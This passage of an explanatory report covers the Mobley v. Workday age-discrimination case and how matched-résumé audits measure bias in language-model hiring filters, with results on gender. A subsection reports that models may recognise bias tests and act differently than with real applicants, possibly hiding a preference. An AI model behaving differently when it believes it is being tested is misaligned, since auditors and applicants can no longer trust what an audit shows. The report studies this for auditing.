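The company also pointed out that Mobley and the four people supporting his motion did not meet the minimum requirements for some of the jobs they applied for. Some had received interviews or offers, and some had left signs of their age off their applications. Lin held that people can challenge a disparate impact without proving that they would have got the job, because the harm they allege is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still affect whether they receive damages. She acknowledged that Mobley might find it hard to prove a disparity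 statistically in a group that mixes qualified and unqualified applicants.

Lin applied a low standard, which she called "loosely akin to a plausibility standard." The decision's only direct consequence was that potential members would receive notice. She did not decide whether Workday's tools disadvantage older applicants. She left for later whether any disparity came from Workday's algorithms or from the employers' preferences, and whether the AI works the same way for every customer. Workday could still ask her to break up the collective once more evidence was available.

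The notice took months to arrange. Workday bought the company HiredScore in 2024, and HR Dive reported that by August 2025 the criteria for listing employers included two HiredScore features, Spotlight and Fetch, as well as Candidate Skills Match. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch brings past applicants to recruiters' attention. The parties settled the notice plan on December 2, 2025, and potential members had until March 7, 2026, to opt in, according to the radio station KCCR.

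Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people joined the case. That number depends on who heard about the case and decided to join, and nobody had to show that age had lowered their score, so it can't be used to estimate how many people the software harmed. Workday had warned in 2025 that notice could reach hundreds of millions of people, but that estimate didn't account for the limits in Lin's definition.

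### Which laws apply

Workday also argued that the ADEA lets only existing employees, not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants, which Workday took as evidence that the current law excludes them. On March 6, 2026, Lin ruled against the company. According to HR Dive, she answered that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments based on failed amendments. She also held that earlier rulings in her district protecting applicants remained good law, even though the Supreme Court has since ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

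A motion to dismiss tests only whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if their allegations were true. Some coverage treated the order as a turning point, but Bussing, an employment lawyer who read it, summed up its effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The question of whether applicants can bring such claims may also come back on appeal. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have ruled that they cannot, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately, but Lin refused in July 2026 because a mid-case appeal would not move the case forward, according to Law360's running list of rulings, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. President Trump's April 2025 order telling federal agencies to stop using disparate impact does not prevent private lawsuits like this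 one.

The plaintiffs also brought claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In March Lin dismissed those claims because the complaint did not connect the alleged discrimination to California, where Workday has its headquarters. The plaintiffs then added that California is where Workday designs, maintains and controls the tools and where the screening and rejection of their applications originate. HR Dive notes that Workday did not challenge those statements.

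Workday argued instead that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too, and that California was reaching beyond its borders by protecting applicants in other states. Lin rejected both arguments on June 22, 2026. As Maatman and colleagues explain, she relied on *Raines*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. She also found that California law can apply to conduct inside the state even when the applicant lives elsewhere. The ruling affects both age and gender claims because the plaintiffs bring both under the California law. Their age claims could therefore survive even if a higher court later rejects Lin's reading of the ADEA.

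### What discovery has revealed

In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand evidence from the other and from third parties. So far, discovery has made very little public about how Workday's tools rate older and younger applicants.

This is partly because the plaintiffs' lawyers started slowly. In January, Lin wrote in the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had held a list of Workday's customers since October 7, 2025, but had not subpoenaed any of them. Their motion to bring the case as a class action was due two days after the order, and Lin had to cancel the deadline.

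Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, but on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that the company did not have to hand over the test data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. The plaintiffs objected that Workday had advertised its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet," but Beeler ruled that mentioning that the tests existed did not waive the privilege. The ruling is not evidence of whether the tests found bias.

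But it may affect how other companies carry out their audits. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing so that the results stay confidential. In *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, Strydom (2026) concludes that an employer that may have to defend its use of a filter can't count on seeing the vendor's tests and should gather its own evidence.

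The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. Beeler refused the request because they had not shown that Workday controlled the data. Meanwhile, some of the employers they had subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday. Lin sent back the question of whether Workday at least possessed the data, since they were on its servers. Strydom reports that in July 2026 the court decided Workday did not possess the data, because they are in separate password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to enter freely.

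Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so these documents could show whether it knew of possible disparities. They are less likely to help with the age claim, because the standard federal workforce report breaks down employees by sex and race but not age.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to reject the proposed class action, which also covers sex, race and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the two filings, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the great majority of the 15,000 people who joined the collective. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

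If that account is accurate, the plaintiffs still lack the central piece of evidence for their age claim. In 2025, Lin expected that graduation years or work histories could often stand in for missing ages. Auditors can infer age from these details, as a filter can, but only if they obtain the data and applicants left the dates in.

Workday also argues from the plaintiffs' own declarations, which name 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. The applicants describe the same outcomes from both groups, either rejection or silence. This undermines the idea that Workday's AI caused all the rejections, since fewer than one in five of these employers had turned on a disputed feature. But it is weak evidence that the features are fair. If a filter cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 4% to 3% while younger applicants' chance stayed at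 4%, the older applicants' impact ratio would be 0.75, yet nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and consider whether the applicants can pursue their claims as a group. She could rule either way without deciding whether Workday's software discriminates.

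## How tests with matched résumés work, and what can mislead them

The Workday plaintiffs still lack the data they need about other applicants. A matched-résumé test avoids this problem because the auditor invents the applicants. The woman who applied twice to iTutorGroup had only one pair of applications, but researchers use thousands, so they can distinguish a preference from chance. Economists developed the method to study human employers, and researchers now apply it to language models.

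### From newspaper advertisements to language models

Early hiring audits sent pairs of trained actors to real interviews. But no two actors are identical, and because the actors knew the purpose of the study, they could influence the result without meaning to. Written applications avoid both problems.

The best-known experiment with written applications is about race. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They based these on real résumés from job websites, changing the schools and employers so that résumés from one city could be used in the other. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés. One stronger and one weaker résumé, picked at random, had distinctively Black names such as Lakisha Washington,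 and the other two had distinctively White names such as Emily Walsh.

The researchers found the names in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many of those asked did not see as Black.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Names were assigned to résumés at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain this gap. The two groups did equally well for 88% of the advertisements, usually because nobody got a call. The gap was 4.1 percentage points among the stronger résumés and 2.3 among the weaker ones, so a test that used only weak résumés would have found a smaller effect.

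The study of 83,000 applications to 108 companies mentioned earlier is Kline, Rose and Walters's *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. Each job was meant to receive four pairs of applications, sent a day or two apart so that the employer would not notice. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points.

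Because each company received so many applications, the researchers could also compare companies. On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but that average hid the fact that some companies favored men and others favored women. The standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 percentage points, larger than the average racial gap.

Experiments on employers reveal little about the employers' software, because researchers learn whether somebody contacted an applicant but not whether a filter or a recruiter made the decision. Kline and colleagues found that contact gaps varied little between the outside companies that power employers' hiring websites, so screening software probably doesn't explain why some employers discriminate more than others. All the software could still share the same bias. Kline and colleagues also made sure that their invented applicants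 passed any personality test, so they did not test filters that score such tests.

Auditors can test a language model directly. In *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2024) paired each of 1,920 job advertisements from Flanders with 18 résumés and had ChatGPT score all 34,560 combinations for the likelihood of an interview, which took about eight hours. The résumés for each job differed only in the name. A human recruiter would notice this, but ChatGPT received each résumé in a separate request, without access to the others.

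In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each by changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race and gender. Real applications contain odd phrasing and uneven careers that invented ones often lack.

Both studies tested a model with the researchers' own instructions. An employer's filter may give the same model different instructions, run résumés through a parser first and apply a cutoff score afterward, and any of these differences could change the result.

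### The steps of a test

The auditor first chooses which jobs to test. A filter may favor men for one occupation and women for another, so a test of a single job can't support a claim about hiring in general. For their experiment on 14 language models, mentioned earlier, Gao and colleagues sampled 6,007 entry-level US job postings from companies like those Kline and colleagues had studied.

The auditor next needs résumés that sometimes pass the filter and sometimes fail, because the test can't detect a preference if every résumé passes. The auditor then adds the cue. Gao and colleagues built four candidates for each job posting and gave each candidate four names in turn, those of a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. This produced two man-woman pairs per candidate, one for each race, and 48,048 pairs in all.

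The instructions to the model have to stay the same throughout. In this experiment, they told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the candidate should get a phone screen. The model received one candidate at a time, along with the company, job title, location and date of the posting, but not the full job description that a real filter would normally have. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. They then compared the two decisions within each pair.

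### Comparing decisions within pairs

The oldest model in the experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, provides convenient numbers for working through the statistics.

| Decision on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the man passed | 1,750 |
| Only the woman passed | 827 |
| Both passed or both failed | 45,471 |
| Total | 48,048 |

The gap in selection rates is the difference between the first two counts, divided by the total:

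$$\frac{1{,}750 - 827}{48{,}048} \approx 0.0192$$

Men therefore passed 1.92 percentage points more often than women. The 45,471 pairs with equal decisions don't show which gender was favored, because each adds the same amount to the men's count as to the women's, but they do affect the size of the gap. If the same 2,577 unequal pairs had come from a test ten times as large, the gap would have been only 0.19 points, but the split of 1,750 to 827 would have been equally strong evidence of a gap in men's favor.

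McNemar's test checks whether chance could have produced that split. If gender made no difference, each unequal pair would be as likely to favor the woman as the man, like a coin toss, and about 1,289 would go each way. With *b* for the pairs in which only the man passed and *c* for those in which only the woman did, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(923-1)^2}{2{,}577} \approx 330$$

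Chance alone would push this number above 3.84 about one time in twenty, so a value of 330 practically rules out chance. Its square root is about 18, which is comparable to the *z* in the earlier formula for separate groups. That formula gives only about 10 for the same selection rates. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation between jobs and between résumés.

A test can find strong evidence of a gap that is small. GPT-3.5-turbo passed about 91% of all candidates, which works out at roughly 92% of men and 90% of women. The women's impact ratio is about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold, although the model rejected women about a quarter more often than men.

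McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but here each job posting supplied eight pairs. If something in a posting leads the model to favor men, all eight may show the same preference. In the worst case, the eight would always agree, leaving only 6,006 independent observations. The test statistic would then fall from 330 to about 41, and the conclusion would still hold. Gao and colleagues accounted for the similarity between pairs by repeatedly drawing whole postings at random from their data and recalculating the gap, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.71 to 2.13 points.

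They also had to allow for testing many models. Suppose none of the 13 models they tested on gender had a preference. With independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 0.49$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.004. One model, Gemma 4 31B, had a *p*-value of 0.023, so its gap is significant as a single test but not as one of 13. A less strict method limits the share of false alarms among the positive findings. Kline and colleagues set that limit at 5% and identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, so at most about one of the 23 should be a mistake.

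### Does the format of the question decide the result?

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, investigated whether the same models would show different biases in different test formats. They had reason to expect this because in FairFund-Bench, an earlier benchmark about charitable aid, models had favored minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking appeals side by side. If hiring worked the same way, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same filter.

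The researchers sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B) and three others (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). The requests concerned job applicants, people seeking credit and emergency patients. Each area had 12 basic profiles, which the researchers combined with 40 names signaling race and gender. The models either rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four profiles, with ties allowed. Before collecting any data, the researchers set as their main question whether the effect of a Black name in hiring would reverse between rating and ranking.

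They found no such reversal. They also planned 36 comparisons across the three areas and three formats, 27 by race and nine by gender, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White names (interval 0.002 to 0.092), which would be significant as the only comparison but not as one of 36. In the yes-or-no format, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, and the interval included zero. Having the models submit decisions through a software function, as an automated hiring system might, made no detectable difference either.

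A finding of no bias means little unless the test could have detected one. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the rankings of emergency patients and tested whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

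The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. This matters because the disputed effects are small. The largest ranking penalty in the charity benchmark was 0.067 positions.

Equivalence tests offer better evidence about small effects because they check whether the data rule out an effect of a given size, rather than whether the effect differs from zero. For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a racial gap in ratings as large as the 0.090 points in the charity benchmark. After adding 12,000 profile placements to the ranking data, they could also rule out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as 0.067 positions. They chose to add these placements after seeing their first estimate, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence than a preplanned test, and they reported it separately. In the rankings for credit and emergency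 care, a penalty of that size remains possible.

So the format of the question probably does not reverse racial bias in hiring for these five models, at least when they may give ties. But the hiring results rest on only 12 basic profiles and don't show that the models are unbiased in every setting. Gao and colleagues, who used thousands of job postings, found that one of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, passed candidates with Black names 1.04 points more often than those with White names. Vohra and Ravikiran report their yes-or-no result only for all five models together, which could hide a preference in one of them.

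### Order effects and forced choices

In the same rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that being listed first mattered about as much as any demographic cue.

An order effect can look like discrimination. Suppose a model chooses between two otherwise identical candidates, a man and a woman, and picks the first one 60% of the time, whatever their gender. If the auditor always lists the man first, men win 60% of the choices and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. If the auditor lists each gender first equally often, each wins half the time. Auditors can also avoid the problem by having the model score each résumé in a separate request, but they will then miss any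 order effect in a filter that compares candidates side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because a model that has to rank identical applications can only choose arbitrarily, and position may be the only consistent influence on its choice. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without the option of declining to choose between equally qualified candidates. Some models declined nearly every time they could, and others rarely did. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose between the man and the woman in every pair, but Llama 3.1 8B declined in only 18% of pairs.

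Letting a model decline to choose between two résumés can change how biased it appears. Claude Sonnet 4 declined in 96% of the software engineering pairs and picked the woman in nearly all the rest, a gap of about four percentage points. If it had to choose every time, the result would depend mostly on its choices in the 96% of pairs where it had declined, which a test with the option to decline doesn't measure.

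Castleman and colleagues also report that the option to decline reversed the models' racial preference among software engineers. But their race and gender figures for that job are identical for all nine models, which suggests a copying error.

Whether a test should force the filter to choose between matched résumés depends on how the employer uses the filter. An employer with ten interview slots and 50 equally good applicants has to choose somehow, and a forced choice shows whom the filter would favor. If the filter scores each applicant separately and passes everyone above a cutoff, a forced choice exaggerates differences that might never affect a decision.

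### Changes in wording and layout

Gaebler and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the wording of the instructions. They had a model translate the instructions into another language and back, which changed "teacher" to "educator" and "fit" to "suitability." The measured effects of race and gender changed only slightly more than chance would explain.

Averages over several models can hide larger changes in one of them. When Castleman and colleagues reworded their instructions by hand, the nine models became only slightly more likely on average to decline to choose between equal candidates, but Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 37% to 89%. When one candidate was better, the share of cases in which Gemma picked that candidate fell from 96% to 69%.

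A wording test can mislead if the names being compared appear on profiles of different strength. In Vohra and Ravikiran's first analysis, new wording seemed to create a large penalty for Black names. But each profile had received only some of the names, and the Black names were on weaker profiles. Even under the original wording, profiles with Black names averaged 2.96 points and those with White names 3.39. The penalty disappeared once the researchers compared names on the same profiles.

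The layout and style of a résumé can matter as much as the instructions. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 102 candidate profiles and presented the same facts from each in five ways, for example as bullet points, as paragraphs or with the errors software makes when extracting text from a document. Across six small open models, these changes altered 28.5% to 45.6% of decisions about which of two candidates was better, counting changes to or from a tie.

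The man's and the woman's résumé should therefore look exactly alike. If their layouts differ, many unequal decisions will have nothing to do with gender. These decisions will cancel out over many pairs if the auditor assigns layouts at random, but they will bias the result if one gender gets the better layout more often. Small models may be unusually sensitive to layout, though, and Chen and Xiao tested none of the leading commercial models.

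### What the cue tells the filter

A first name can suggest social class as well as gender or race. If the Black names in a test are more common in poor families, the test may partly measure a preference for wealthier applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by comparing the callback rate for each name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no clear sign that employers treated individual first names differently within the same race and gender. Both studies tested human employers, but a language model is trained on far more text about each name than any recruiter has read. An auditor therefore can't assume that the same names are safe to use when testing a model.

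Some auditors use a more explicit cue than a name, such as an award or a club. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided these because an employer may infer more than race from membership in a group. Castleman and colleagues tested both kinds of cue on equally qualified candidates and let the models decline to choose. When names were the cue, the models picked White men about as often as they picked other groups. When awards and organizations were the cue, they picked White men 14% of the time and the other groups 24% on average. The experiment can't show whether the models responded more strongly to an explicit mention of the group or treated the awards as evidence of merit or commitment.

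Kline and colleagues dealt with this problem when they tested for discrimination by sexual orientation. Some of their applicants listed an LGBTQ club, and others listed a political or academic club. Comparing the two groups shows whether employers reacted to the kind of club or just to club membership.

Religion and age are harder than gender to signal without signaling something else. A Muslim name usually suggests an ethnic background too. An older applicant normally has a longer work history, so the résumés in an age pair can't be otherwise identical and still look natural.

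A test that varies only names also misses bias that works through proxies such as career gaps. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a filter that deletes names and pronouns before scoring would pass such a test perfectly. Yet in their data, a simple model could predict applicants' gender quite accurately after they removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges.

### When a model recognizes the test

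If a language model treats obvious tests of discrimination more carefully than ordinary applications, an audit may not show how it treats real applicants. The model could treat men and women equally in the test but not in real use. It could also overcorrect and favor women only in the test. The auditor can't tell from the test results alone which, if either, is happening.

Lippens saw a sign of this behavior in ChatGPT. When he asked it to compare two nearly identical candidates and pointed out their different ethnic backgrounds, it replied that it could not discriminate. It did not say this when he submitted the candidates separately and asked only for scores.

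Vohra and Ravikiran measured how often models recognized a test by showing them requests they had received earlier and asking what the purpose had been. When the four candidates in a ranking had the same profile and names suggesting different races, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so just as often when the four profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the repeated text was probably a stronger clue than the racial cues. When the profiles also differed in quality, the share fell to 2%, and it was zero for requests with a single profile.

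These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers ask the question. In a multiple-choice version, one option was a test of fairness or demographic bias. The models chose it for 70% of the rankings with varied profiles, and for 74% of similar rankings in which all four names shared a race and gender. The second group contained no demographic comparison, so the option itself must have prompted the answer.

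The models ranked the candidates in every matched set as tied, including in sets where the candidates differed only in a hobby. This could mean the models recognized the test and hid a preference, or that they gave identical candidates equal ranks, as the instructions allowed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because recognition and identical text always occurred together. The result suggests that showing a model near-copies side by side is a poor way to look for bias. Presenting candidates one at a time, or among others of varying quality, makes the test less obvious.

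### Can the filter tell good candidates from bad ones?

A filter that picked applicants at random would pass any matched-résumé test, given enough pairs. Auditors therefore also need to check whether a filter picks people who would do the job well. This is difficult with real applicants, because nobody finds out how the rejected ones would have performed.

Castleman and colleagues constructed pairs of résumés in which one candidate was known to be better qualified. They took 186 job descriptions and wrote résumés that met exactly the listed requirements. They then made better versions by adding one to three of the employer's preferred qualifications, and worse versions by removing one to three of the required ones. A valid filter should pick the candidate who has all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

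When the candidates differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in about 90% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in fewer than half. When they differed by three, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 99% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B about 82%. For most models, the great majority of errors were refusals to choose rather than wrong choices. On versions of real résumés from an online forum, the success rate fell by a further nine points on average. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

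This test measures whether a model detects listed qualifications, which is only part of validity. It can't show whether the employer asked for the right qualifications or whether the person chosen would do the job well.

A model can also make valid selections and still treat groups unequally. For example, it may reliably pick the better candidate when two differ in qualifications, but favor one gender whenever they are equally qualified. In a competitive job with many similar applicants, that preference could decide who gets an interview.

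### Checks for a sound test

Before running the test, an auditor should make sure that the two résumés in a pair differ only in the cue. This takes extra care when a language model writes them, because a model that writes a complete résumé for a man and another for a woman may give them different achievements. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup and an academic coauthor, recommends writing a neutral résumé first and adding the cue in a separate step. It also recommends using models from different developers to write and score the résumés, in case a model prefers its own style. Every name should appear on every résumé, or at least on equally good ones.

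The auditor should also confirm that the filter recognizes the cue. If a model can't tell that a name belongs to a woman, equal scores for that name don't show how it treats women. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by asking the models to state the race and gender of each invented applicant. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched what the researchers had intended.

The test has to be large enough to detect the gap. If about 5% of pairs end in unequal decisions, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, an auditor needs roughly 1,100 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.92 points. A gap one-tenth as large would require about 100 times as many. The auditor can check whether the analysis works in practice by planting a disparity of known size. A comparison between two sets of names from the same group should show no difference, and if it shows one, something is wrong with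 the test. The auditor should choose the main comparison before seeing any results and report the number of other comparisons. Yashwant and colleagues ran 90 evaluations to demonstrate their method, and one of the borderline results was for the neutral résumés, which carried no demographic cue.

Finally, the test should use the filter as the employer has set it up, with the same model, instructions, question format and cutoff. Even a setting that seems unrelated to fairness can change the result. Vohra and Ravikiran ran most of their tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off. When they turned it on for two models, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009. This check was small and exploratory, but an employer who turns reasoning on after an audit can't assume the old result still applies.

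## What matched-résumé tests find on gender

Most recent matched-résumé tests find that language models slightly favor women when deciding whom to interview. When researchers ask for a salary instead, the models usually suggest a higher one for the man. The studies differ in which models they test, how they signal gender and what tasks they set, and any of these might explain why their results differ on which gender the models favor.

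### Yes-or-no decisions

In the phone-screen experiment by Gao and colleagues, the 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo passed men more often than women, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models passed women more often, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no gap.

| Model | Candidates passed | Women's lead over men, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 5.80 | 5.48 to 6.12 |
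| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 2.12 | 1.82 to 2.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 1.85 | 1.65 to 2.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 0.84 | 0.52 to 1.18 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | 0.68 | 0.43 to 0.93 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 0.67 | 0.43 to 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 0.53 | 0.34 to 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
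| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 0.03 | −0.22 to 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | −0.11 | −0.35 to 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | −1.92 | −2.13 to −1.71 |

Most of these gaps would barely change an employer's selection rates. For 12 of the models, the less favored gender's impact ratio is at least 0.95. Claude 3 Haiku is the exception because it passed so few candidates. It passed about 28% of the women and 22% of the men, so the men's impact ratio is about 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold.

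Besides leaving out the job description, the experiment used several models that are old, or small and cheap versions of newer ones, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems. The paper also doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b passed 45% of candidates in the gender test but only 13% in the race test, although the instructions were the same. Something besides the names probably changed between the two runs, but the comparison within each pair can still be sound.

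### Choosing between two candidates

When a model has to choose between two candidates, even a slight preference can decide the outcome. Wang and colleagues gave this task to 29 models, 20 post-trained and nine only pre-trained. They generated 100 candidate profiles for each of 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of US employment. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status, so the models did not have to infer gender from a name. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

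Because the qualifications differed, the researchers used a regression to estimate how gender would affect the choice between otherwise equal candidates. For the post-trained models, the result was

$$\log\frac{P(\text{woman chosen})}{P(\text{man chosen})} \approx 0.119, \qquad \frac{P(\text{woman chosen})}{P(\text{man chosen})} \approx e^{0.119} \approx 1.13$$

The models would choose the woman about 53 times out of 100 and the man 47 times, which Wang and colleagues describe as selecting women 13% more often. All 20 post-trained models favored women. On average, being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education.

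The paper gives a figure of 4% for human employers, from a review of 169 experiments with matched applications. But the two percentages measure different things. The human figure compares callback rates, and an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while in the models' task, choosing one candidate always means rejecting the other.

If the pairs were drawn at random from a pool with equal numbers of men and women, half of each woman's rivals would be women. She would win about 51.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for a man, so the models would select women only 6% more often. If many applicants competed for a single place and the same preference applied, the figure would approach 13%. The models may well favor women more than human employers do, but the difference isn't necessarily as large as the gap between 13% and 4%.

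In the ten matched pairs of models mentioned earlier, post-training raised women's advantage in the odds from about 3% to 13%.

Bone and colleagues found a smaller effect in ten pairs of their own, with names as the only sign of gender. Post-training raised women's chance of being chosen by 1.1 points relative to men's, or by only 0.5 points without one unusual model, Nemotron Nano 3. The shift Wang and colleagues measured is equivalent to about 2.5 points when candidates are evenly matched. Both studies link post-training to a preference for women, but its size depends heavily on the models and perhaps on how clearly the résumé states gender.

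The post-trained models also gave women more credit than men for the same skills and experience. When a résumé listed no work experience, women's odds advantage fell from about 15% to 10%. A test that used only résumés without work experience would therefore underestimate the preference.

Names alone can produce a larger preference than the one Wang and colleagues found. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and others from 2024 and early 2025. Each model received every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time.

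Across 70 professions, the 22 models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and each model favored women by a statistically significant margin. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced the labels between the CVs, the preference disappeared, which confirms that the names caused it.

The models also chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, so position influenced them more than gender did. Swapping the names prevents this from creating a false preference for women, but the order effect can still make a real preference look smaller. When a model picks the first candidate both times it sees a pair, it picks the woman once and the man once, which pulls the overall result toward 50%.

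### Salary estimates that favor men

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that models estimated higher salaries for men than for women. They turned each of 2,484 anonymized résumés into 12 versions, a male and a female one for each of six racial or ethnic groups. They gave all of them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, prompting each model to act first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior HR expert with fairness training.

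The male versions received a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the average estimate for women, or from $756 to $2,715 a year.

But the versions differed in more than the candidate's name. In one example, Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her) is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager," while Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him) is a "technical" professional and a "technical lead." Their work history, education and skills are identical. A model might estimate a higher salary for a technical lead than for a people manager even if both were men.

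To separate the two influences, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and combined each set of identity details with each set of descriptions:

| | Wording typical of the female versions | Wording typical of the male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, title and pronouns | Original female version | New combination |
| Man's name, title and pronouns | New combination | Original male version |

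Comparing the two rows shows the effect of the name, title and pronouns when the wording stays the same. Comparing the two columns shows the effect of the wording when the identity details stay the same. The two effects add up to the full gap between the original versions. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter, as percentages of the average salary for the original female versions:

| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Gendered wording | Full gap |
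|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |

For DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary even when every other word was the same. These details accounted for 59% of DeepSeek's gap and about a third of the gap for the other two. GPT-4o-mini's gap came from the other wording. When the models were acting as a senior HR expert, only Llama showed a clear effect of these details (1.99%), while the other wording still affected all four models. GPT-3.5 was no longer available for this experiment.

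Only the effect of the identity details is direct evidence that a model treats men and women differently. The wording of the descriptions could still act as a proxy for gender and disadvantage women if they tend to describe themselves in terms linked to lower pay. But Keita and colleagues chose the descriptions to fit stereotypes, so their results can't show how large this effect would be for real applicants.

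The models' other outputs differed less clearly by gender. When suggesting jobs, they put a managerial job first slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. Their written recommendations used more adjectives conveying warmth for women, but in the smaller experiment the résumé's wording explained most of this difference. Judging the models only by their job suggestions would have made them look less biased than judging them by salary.

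### Do older models favor men?

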